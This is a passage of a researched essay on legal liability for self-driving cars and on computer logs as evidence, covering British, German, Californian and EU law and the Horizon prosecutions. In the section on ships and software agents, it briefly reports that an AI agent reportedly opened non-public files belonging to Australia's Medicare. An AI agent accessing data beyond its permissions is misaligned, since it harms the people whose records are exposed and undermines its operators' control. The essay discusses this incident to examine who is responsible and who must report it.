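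- **Tampering.** She has no immunity if she deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the feature works outside its approved conditions, or knows that somebody else has done so.
- **Parking and tolls.** She answers for where the car is standing if she chooses to leave it there, and for unpaid road charges.

Britain's rule on takeover requests is clearer than Germany's 2017 duty to respond "without delay". A British user can wait until the last second of the takeover period without committing an offence. Until then, the car must keep driving safely. When the time is up, it must sound another alert and deal safely with a user who does not respond. If it deals with that user unsafely, for instance by stopping somewhere dangerous, the user regains protection. A driver who falls asleep would therefore not automatically be responsible for a bad stop by the car.

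In a criminal trial, however, the user must prove that the self-driving feature was on and that the period had not ended. English courts normally require a defendant to prove such a point only on the balance of probabilities, but even that is hard without the car's records. The Act allows ministers to make companies collect data and share it with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers. It does not itself give the user a copy, so the regulations need to do that.

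### London's supervised taxis

On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying passengers in London in cars that drive themselves with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, argues that the insurer-pays-first rule probably does not cover most accidents in such cars. Under the 2018 Act's definition, a car that someone must monitor is not legally driving itself, even if its software does all the steering and braking.

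The official trial rules support this reading. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) requires safety drivers to monitor the road and the car's systems, and to be ready to resume control even if the car does not ask them to. By contrast, the department's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) excludes any vehicle that needs a safety driver. Vehicles accepted for the pilot go on the 2018 list, and their operators must carry insurance covering the insurer's liability under the 2018 Act. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) reports that the passenger permit rules took effect on 15 May 2026, ahead of the rest of the 2024 Act. These permits can cover vehicles still on trial, so having one does not show that a car is legally self-driving.

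A pedestrian hit by a supervised self-driving taxi has to bring an ordinary claim. If the safety driver was careless, the motor insurer pays. But if the car swerved too suddenly for the driver to react, the pedestrian must prove that the car was defective or that one of the companies was negligent, which means examining the car's software. If the same car had passed its tests and been driving without supervision, the insurer would have paid without that dispute. People hit by less proven vehicles therefore have weaker protection. Parliament could correct this by extending the 2018 Act to trial vehicles whose software is doing the driving.

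The safety driver is also in much the same position as Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe. The code holds the organisers responsible for running the trial safely and suggests that they consider using more than one safety driver. A company's failure to follow the code may count against it in court, but following the code does not guarantee that the company will avoid liability. The code therefore gives an injured person some evidence but does not specify who will pay.

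### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's driverless law took effect in July 2021 as sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act. It allows cars without a driver in approved areas, provided that a "technical supervisor", a person who may be in a control centre, can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the car all the time. If the car meets something it cannot handle, it must stop in a safe state by itself and ask for help. The supervisor then has to:

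1. assess the manoeuvre the car suggests, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, and approve it if it is safe
2. switch off the driving function immediately when the car signals that this is necessary
3. act on the car's reports about its own technical condition
4. contact the passengers when the car has stopped itself

These duties are much easier to perform than Vasquez's because they begin when the car signals for help. A supervisor who ignores a signal is clearly at fault, but bears little responsibility if none comes. The law is weakest when the car fails to detect that it needs help, because no person has a duty to notice the problem.

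The registered keeper is strictly liable and pays first, up to the cap that the 2017 law set for automated driving. The keeper must also insure the supervisor's liability. When a company runs its own taxi fleet, the cost falls on a business that knows the system well. A small bus company that has bought two shuttles also pays first, and then depends on its insurer to dispute liability with the maker.

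The keeper has to store data that would settle many such arguments, including the car's position and speed, the times when the supervisor approved manoeuvres, commands sent from outside, and the delay and bandwidth of the radio link. The delay and bandwidth can show whether a slow person or a slow connection caused a late answer. Such a record would have made the invented cargo drone accident in the Legal Case study much easier to judge.

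### China's draft and California's notices

China may adopt a division of liability by SAE level similar to S&P Global's. In *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, Huang (2026) reported in August that the Chinese government seemed inclined to make the carmaker responsible for violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is on. The rule would be easy to understand, but a difference of a second or two in the timing of the handover could move responsibility for a crash from the company to the driver. Legislators may still change the draft.

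In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but had nobody to fine. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to send the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The notice carries no fine, but it gives the state's Department of Motor Vehicles a record of violations, and the department can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

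California has also set duties for emergencies, after driverless cars drove into fire scenes and blocked ambulances. Since July 2026, a remote human operator has had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, and the company has had to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an electronic order, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Compliance with these duties can be timed, unlike compliance with a duty to "monitor the system".

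Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds duties from July 2028. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. After a crash or a breakdown that blocks traffic, the company must immediately send a local technician who can drive or tow the car away. If one of its cars obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, a city or county can sue the company for up to $10,000 per vehicle. A large company could easily afford that, so the quarterly statistics the state must publish for each company may do more to change behaviour.

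The systems differ most on who has to act while the car is driving:

| Rules | Who pays an injured person first | Who can face punishment | Who must intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, user-in-charge (2024 Act, due 2027) | The car's insurer | The company, by penalties for traffic infractions and prosecution over safety information; the user, for her remaining duties | The user, before the takeover period ends |
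| Britain, nobody in charge (2024 Act, due 2027) | The car's insurer | The company and the licensed operator | The licensed operator, when it detects a problem |
| London's supervised taxis, 2026 | The motor insurer if the safety driver was negligent; otherwise whichever company the victim can prove liable | The safety driver, much like any driver; possibly the company | The safety driver, at any moment |
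| Germany, driverless cars (2021) | The keeper and its insurer | The keeper, maker or supervisor, each for its own breaches | The technical supervisor, when the car signals |
| China, Level 3 (draft, 2026) | The carmaker, while the system is on | The carmaker, for violations while the system is on | The driver, after a takeover request, under SAE's definition |
| California, driverless cars | Whoever is liable under ordinary negligence and product liability law | The company, through its permit; from 2028, by local penalties | Remote staff and, from 2028, local technicians |

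Some reformers want to divide responsibility more finely. In *자율주행차 사고 나면 누구 책임?*, Seol (2026) reported a speech given in August at a seminar in South Korea's parliament by Kim Jong-gap, a non-executive director of the country's road traffic authority. Kim argued that investigators should ask who had which role and whether they carried it out, instead of who was driving. The roles he listed include operating companies, makers, system suppliers, safety managers, remote assistants and maintenance firms. This is a fair basis for punishment, which ought to depend on each person's own conduct. But victims seeking compensation would be burdened if they had to work out which of these parties was responsible, so compensation needs a rule like Britain's that makes one party pay first.

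### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers much more than cars. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. Software counts as a product whether it runs inside a machine or on a remote server. The directive also covers digital services that a product needs to work, such as traffic data for a navigation system. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

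The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But unlike the 1985 rules, the directive lets courts order the company to disclose evidence and sometimes requires them to presume the defect or the causal link. In a hypothetical case, a driverless delivery van sold in March 2027 hits a woman crossing a street at night that June, and she loses €400,000.

1. She sues the maker. She could also sue the supplier of the driving software, because each can be liable for the whole sum, and she does not have to show that either was careless.
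2. She presents enough to make her claim plausible: the police report, her medical records and a witness who saw that the van did not slow down. The court then orders the maker to disclose the sensor record, the software version and its night-time test results. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the van was defective. It would do the same if she showed that the van broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction had caused her injuries.
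4. Suppose instead that the maker hands over everything, and her expert can say only that the software probably failed to recognise her. If the technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that she has shown they are likely.
5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. If the record shows that she stepped out from behind a lorry 0.8 seconds before the impact, a van travelling at 50 km/h had about 11 metres left. It would have needed 12 metres to stop even if it had braked hard at once, so she would probably lose her claim against the maker.
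6. If she wins but was 20% to blame, national law may reduce her award to €320,000.

The maker cannot avoid liability by showing that the van was sound when it left the factory if a later software update under the maker's control caused the failure. It may be able to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict that defence.

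The claimant must still show that a defect is likely for the presumption in the fourth step to apply, so companies exaggerated when they objected that it would cover every case because almost all AI is complex. The disclosure rule has a more practical gap, since a company can only disclose evidence it has. Under the directive, the Benavides family's lawyers would still have had to persuade a court that Tesla's missing crash record existed, or that its loss counted as a failure to disclose. A presumption is therefore most useful where another law has already required the company to keep the data.

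### The proposal the EU withdrew

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not help people unfairly rejected by hiring software, and it applies to makers and suppliers more than to the businesses that use their products. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault caused what the system did.

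The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, objected. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made it unnecessary. That argument holds for a defective van but not for the rejected job applicant, who needs evidence from an employer and must rely on her national law. For harm outside the product rules, European companies still face 27 different systems of fault-based liability, the problem the proposal was meant to reduce.

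### Who is in charge of a ship or a software agent

Shipping has kept one person responsible for each ship. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships to be adopted in May 2026, with a mandatory version due to take effect in 2032. The principles agreed during its drafting require every such ship to have a human master, or captain, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master may be ashore if the technology allows and can change during a voyage, but only one person can be responsible at any time, and that person must have the means to intervene when necessary.

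The last requirement matters most, because without it the master would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. Even with it, some of a master's traditional duties are hard to carry out remotely. The law of the sea requires a master to help people in distress, but a crewless ship may be able to do little more than report those people's position and stand by. The code is clearer than Britain's arrangement about who is in charge, but it covers less about financial liability, which existing maritime law still governs.

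An AI agent, software that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, may have no one in the master's position. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If OpenAI was running the agent itself, it was best placed to monitor and stop it, much as a licensed operator must do for a driverless car in Britain. It is less clear who had a duty to report the incident. Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify the regulator and the people affected when unauthorised access is likely to cause serious harm. If the files contained personal information, that duty probably fell on the Australian agency holding them, which could report only what it had noticed. California requires developers of the most advanced AI to report certain safety incidents to the state, but most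 of the categories depend on death, injury or catastrophic risk. A better rule would require whoever runs an agent to tell the owner of the files within a fixed time. Operators in Britain's self-driving pilot already have to send an initial report of serious occurrences within 24 hours of learning of them.

### Whether company liability slows useful systems

Companies argue that if they must pay for every accident their systems cause, they will launch them later, in fewer places or not at all. If the systems are safer than people, some people will then die in accidents the systems would have prevented. BMW's decision to drop its Level 3 feature is, at most, weak evidence for the companies' claim.

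The main reply is that strict liability costs less for a safer system. Suppose ordinary cars of one model each cause an average of £400 of harm a year, and the automated version causes £250. A maker that has to pay for that harm may add £250 a year to the price of the system, but owners should save about £400 on insurance. A system more dangerous than human drivers would add more to the price than owners saved on insurance, and slowing its launch would be a benefit.

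This calculation leaves out some costs. In Britain, the victim of a human driver has to prove negligence. If a child runs into the road and no careful driver could have stopped, a human driver's insurer pays nothing, but a self-driving car's insurer may have to pay if the car was partly the cause. An automated car that is as safe as a human driver could therefore cost more to insure. Germany largely avoids this difference because the keeper is strictly liable whether a person or the system is driving. One faulty update can also cause crashes across a whole fleet in the same week, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently. Insurers need more capital to cover that risk, even if the average number of crashes is lower.

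There is little evidence on whether liability delays launches. *UK opens door to robotaxis becoming commercial passenger services* (Bambridge, 2026) reported that Waymo, Uber and Lyft all hoped to start commercial services in London in 2026, two years after Parliament made company responsibility the basis of the new law. This suggests that clear liability does not keep large companies away, but the report does not show how many small ones liability deterred.

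Uncertainty may deter companies more than strict liability does. An insurer can set a premium for ordinary compensation more easily than for a $200 million punitive award that judges may later cut or cancel. Clear technical standards would also reduce uncertainty. Jonathan Morrison, head of the US car safety regulator, said his agency wanted tests that let a maker know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

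The objection is therefore a good reason to limit unpredictable penalties and help insurers with fleet-wide failures. But it only weakly supports making injured people prove what went wrong inside the software, because they would then bear losses so that companies could launch sooner. Britain already backs an insurance pool for terrorist attacks, which can also produce many claims at once. A similar pool for software failures would let smaller companies enter the market without reducing what injured people receive.

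## Computer records as evidence in court, 1999–2026

Under Britain's self-driving laws, an insurer suing a car's manufacturer and a user accused of ignoring a takeover request both need proof of what the car did, and most of that proof will come from the car's log.

A log has advantages over a human witness. The system writes it during the event, often timed to a fraction of a second, whereas people are poor judges of whether a warning came two seconds before a crash or eight. Often no person was paying attention. But the company that may have to pay for the crash usually chooses what data the system records, stores that data and supplies the only software that can read it. After the Key Largo crash, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have a record that was in fact on its servers. The same software often runs the system and writes the log, so one fault can spoil both. A flight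 recorder is more trustworthy partly because it is a separate device and safety investigators read it.

### England's presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept computer records out of English criminal trials unless the party relying on them showed that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made the record inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the section. Parliament repealed it in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, with effect from 2000. Since then, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary.

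The old rule in section 69 was weaker than it sounds, because a party could satisfy it without anyone examining the software. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's till computer because she knew how the tills worked. In 1997 the same court admitted a printout from a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong, because the clock had no effect on the alcohol reading. Both decisions were sensible for those cases.

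Supporters of repeal argued that almost every business document now passed through a computer, so the section invited technical objections to sound evidence. Paul Marshall, a barrister, has called the Law Commission's recommendation to repeal it a "colossal" error, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. He thinks it relied on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them. The first belief is reasonable for a printer that produces gibberish, but an accounting program can print a wrong total that looks like a right one.

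### The Horizon prosecutions

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in 1999. Its branches were mostly run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held responsible for losses. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office usually told the subpostmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it controlled access to the records that might have cleared the defendant. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015.

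Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called the helplines 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer or an expert, and in 2007 the judge found against him and ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of £321,000. A subpostmaster could see only the totals on the screen, and any evidence of a fault was in Fujitsu's records.

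A group of 555 subpostmasters got those records examined by suing the Post Office together, backed by a litigation funder. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held in the High Court that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. Bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Much of the evidence came from Fujitsu's own log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. The Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The claimants settled for £57.75 million, which left them about £12 million after costs. Very few defendants could afford litigation on that scale to rebut the presumption that a computer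 was working correctly.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024. The appeal judges said that the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as a real loss that the accused had to disprove.

Solicitors Journal calls the 1999 repeal of section 69 "fatal" to the subpostmasters and says that the Post Office had argued for it. The Ministry of Justice attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. The ministry is right that section 69 might not have saved many subpostmasters, since a Fujitsu employee could have testified that the system was working, and some did. But the presumption made nondisclosure easier to get away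 with, because the prosecution no longer had to prove that its system worked and so did not have to ask the maker about known faults. The accused had to ask instead, often without knowing that a list of faults existed.

### The call for evidence

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), on changing the presumption in England and Wales. The main difficulty is deciding how widely a change should apply. A fraud trial can involve thousands of digital documents, and digital evidence is also common in trials for rape and other serious sexual offences, so requiring proof that every device worked could slow those cases badly. The ministry suggested distinguishing ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence that software itself generates, which would include the shortfalls Horizon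 reported.

Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists had put a more precise proposal to the ministry in 2020. The party relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known errors, its history of changes and its audits. That party would have to prove that the record was reliable only if these raised doubts or did not exist. This would have suited the Horizon cases, where the known error log was the key document. Disclosure would cost little for a well-run system, and a company that keeps no list of faults would have a reason to start one.

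In September 2026 the ministry still listed the consultation as closed, apparently without a decision, and the government that launched it had left office. The presumption therefore still applies in English criminal courts.

### A reliability test for machine output in the United States

American federal courts have no general presumption that computers work, but their rules have a gap for software output offered without an expert. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party to show that, more likely than not, an expert's testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Software that an expert relies on comes under the same scrutiny. A party that offers the output without an expert usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's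 *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

Rule 901(b)(9), the existing rule for the output of a process or system, calls for evidence that the process or system "produces an accurate result". The threshold is low, since the judge only has to find that a jury could reasonably accept the evidence as genuine. The Texas Law Review essay *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. As an extreme example, Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

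Proposed Rule 707, published in August 2025, was an attempt to hold machine-generated evidence to the same standard as expert testimony. When a party offered such evidence without an expert, and it would have counted as expert testimony if a witness had given it, it would have to meet Rule 702's four conditions before the court could admit it. The rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

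The responses were split. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, counts 59 written comments by the deadline, of which three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafted it. The main arguments were about these points:

- **Whether the problem exists yet.** The Department of Justice said that parties offering AI output without an expert had yet to become a real problem, and that judges could already demand an expert. Federal public defenders said that they were seeing such evidence now.
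- **What counts as machine-generated.** WLF (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' association, warned that the rule could catch location data and surveillance footage that courts have long admitted, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.
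- **Who can afford it.** Other commenters feared that the cost of technical experts would favour the richer side.
- **Whether it would encourage the practice.** Some thought that setting out conditions for AI evidence without an expert would give lawyers a route to using it.

The Justice Department had less reason to want the rule than its opponents in court, since prosecutors often offer machine output and defendants often have to answer it. Its argument could still be right, but the defenders' account was more specific. Software that copies a phone's contents may not need an expert, but a program that analyses the messages and identifies the suspect's key contact is drawing a conclusion that would normally need one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules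 Face Decisive Votes*. Her wording describes the problem better, because a conclusion needs a method behind it whether or not anyone calls the program AI.

In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposed rule but did not advance it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. An expert would ordinarily have to explain why the system is reliable, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges would consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. Courts could usefully ask the same questions about any log without a new rule.

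The rule may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years away at the earliest. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, invited experts struggled to distinguish AI output from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by early November officials were moving slowly toward shelving the judiciary's AI rules.

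Rule 707 would have covered only some of a car's records. An entry showing that the car issued a takeover request would probably have fallen outside the rule, because a passenger who testifies that she heard the alarm is not giving expert testimony. The rule would probably have covered an entry stating that the driver was inattentive. Software infers this from camera images, and a person who drew the same conclusion from those images would probably have to qualify as an expert. A lawyer who wanted to use that entry would have had to show how often the camera software is wrong.

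### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Both the English presumption and Rule 707 concern records that already exist. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires certain companies to create and keep them. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and three articles divide the work:

1. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify dangerous situations, to monitor the product after sale and to supervise its operation. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act lists minimum contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results.
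2. Under Article 19, the provider, normally the developer, must keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
3. Under Article 26, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must do the same with the logs under its control. It must also monitor the system and assign trained people to oversee it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI that is part of regulated products. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

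These articles largely do not apply to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to their own approval rules. A carmaker's main logging duties therefore still come from Regulation 157 and national law. By contrast, if the invented waterworks with the missed chlorine alarm used AI in its dosing software as a safety component of the water supply, the software would be high-risk, and a log that overwrote itself after a day would be illegal.

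Six months is still short, and as with the data that German law requires cars to keep, the log can be deleted before a claim is resolved. Regulators can demand the logs, but these articles give an injured person no right to see them, so she would need a court order under other laws, such as the new product liability rules. The articles also don't specify how accurate the clock must be or how to show that nobody has altered an entry. Even for the waterworks, Article 12 does not expressly require a record of when the alarm appeared on the operator's screen, so a company could keep a lawful log that omits the fact in dispute.

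### A takeover request that the driver denies

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway at 100 km/h while its driver watches a film on the dashboard screen. According to the log, the car requested a takeover at 21:14:07. Nobody responded, so it began to brake at 21:14:17 and stopped in its lane seven seconds later. A motorcyclist then hit it from behind and broke his leg. The driver says there was no request and the first thing she noticed was the braking. Whether the log is right determines whether she failed in her duty to take over or the car stopped without giving her a chance to.

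Who has to prove what depends on the country and the type of case:

| Case | What has to be proved about the request | How the court treats the log |
|---|---|---|
| England: the motorcyclist claims against the car's insurer | Usually nothing, because the insurer has to pay whether the feature or the driver caused the accident | It matters later, if the insurer sues the maker |
| England: the state prosecutes the driver once the 2024 Act is in force | She must show that the time for taking over had probably not run out | The court presumes that the computer worked unless there is evidence to the contrary |
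| Germany: the motorcyclist sues the driver | She must prove that she was not at fault | The judge weighs it with the other evidence |
| EU product rules: the motorcyclist sues the maker over a needless stop | He must prove a defect, with help from disclosure orders and presumptions | The maker may have to hand it over |
| United States: the motorcyclist sues the driver | He must prove that she probably ignored a request | The jury may see it if the process appears accurate, and decides how far to believe it |

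The driver is in the weakest position in the English prosecution, where both the burden of proof and the presumption are against her. Her testimony is evidence to the contrary, and a court could decide that it is enough to make the prosecution prove that the system worked, but the subpostmasters' experience suggests that she should not count on this. She needs evidence besides her testimony, and the following facts could settle the matter.

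The software may log "request issued" when it sends the command, without checking that the loudspeaker sounded or that the screen changed. The log entry can then be accurate even if the driver is right that there was no warning. An entry from the loudspeaker's own circuit or from a microphone in the cabin would be much better evidence that the warning sounded.

**Clock synchronisation.** Regulation 157 requires the film to stop when the car requests a takeover, and the streaming company's server records when playback stopped. The car's clock and the server's may disagree, but an event that both recorded can show by how much. Suppose the car's log puts the request at 21:14:07 and the server shows that playback stopped at 21:14:15. Uncorrected, these times suggest that the film kept playing for eight seconds after the request, which would support the driver. But if the car's log shows that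 the film began at 20:31:04 and the server shows 20:31:12, the car's clock was eight seconds behind the server's, and the film stopped at the moment of the request. If the server instead shows that playback stopped at 21:14:25, that is 21:14:17 on the car's clock, when the car began to brake, and her account becomes much more likely. The comparison assumes that neither clock drifted much in the 43 minutes between the two events.

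The House of Lords could ignore the wrong clock on the breath-testing machine because the alcohol reading did not depend on it. In this case, the clock's accuracy matters because the whole dispute is over ten seconds.

A system records some data as events when they happen and takes other data as readings at intervals. If the car checks its loudspeaker every five seconds, a two-second fault may leave no trace, but a fault that silenced it for ten seconds would span at least one check. Similarly, if the camera software stores one reading every two seconds, a record with no glances at the road does not prove that the driver never looked up.

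A system can give each log entry a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the fingerprint before it. Changing an entry later also changes every fingerprint that follows, so a thief or a careless technician can't alter the log unnoticed. The maker could still recalculate the whole chain, so the car has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to somebody independent, such as an insurer or a public authority. Even then, the check shows only that nobody has changed the entry since the system wrote it. Horizon's wrong totals would have passed such a test, because the software had calculated them wrongly before recording them.

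The driver's expert needs the raw data and a way to read them without the maker's software. The expert also needs the exact software version, to try to reproduce the event in an identical car, and the maker's list of known faults. Evidence that a later update fixed a bug that sometimes silenced the alarm would help the driver more than any argument about the log.

German speeding cases show how a court can trust machines and still let the defence check them. Courts there accept readings from officially approved speed cameras unless there are concrete signs of error. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court held that an accused driver is in principle entitled to see the raw data that the authorities hold, even if it is not in the case file. This is fairer than the English presumption, because an independent body has tested the type of camera and the driver can look for the signs of error that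 the court requires.

A car's data are harder to get, because they are often on the maker's servers. If the maker is being sued and withholds them, an English civil court can assume that they would count against it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, who kept the stones. Since the goldsmith would not produce them, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the best quality. But when the driver is prosecuted, the maker is not a party. The court can order the maker to produce the log, but if the log no longer exists, the driver still has to prove that her time had not run out.
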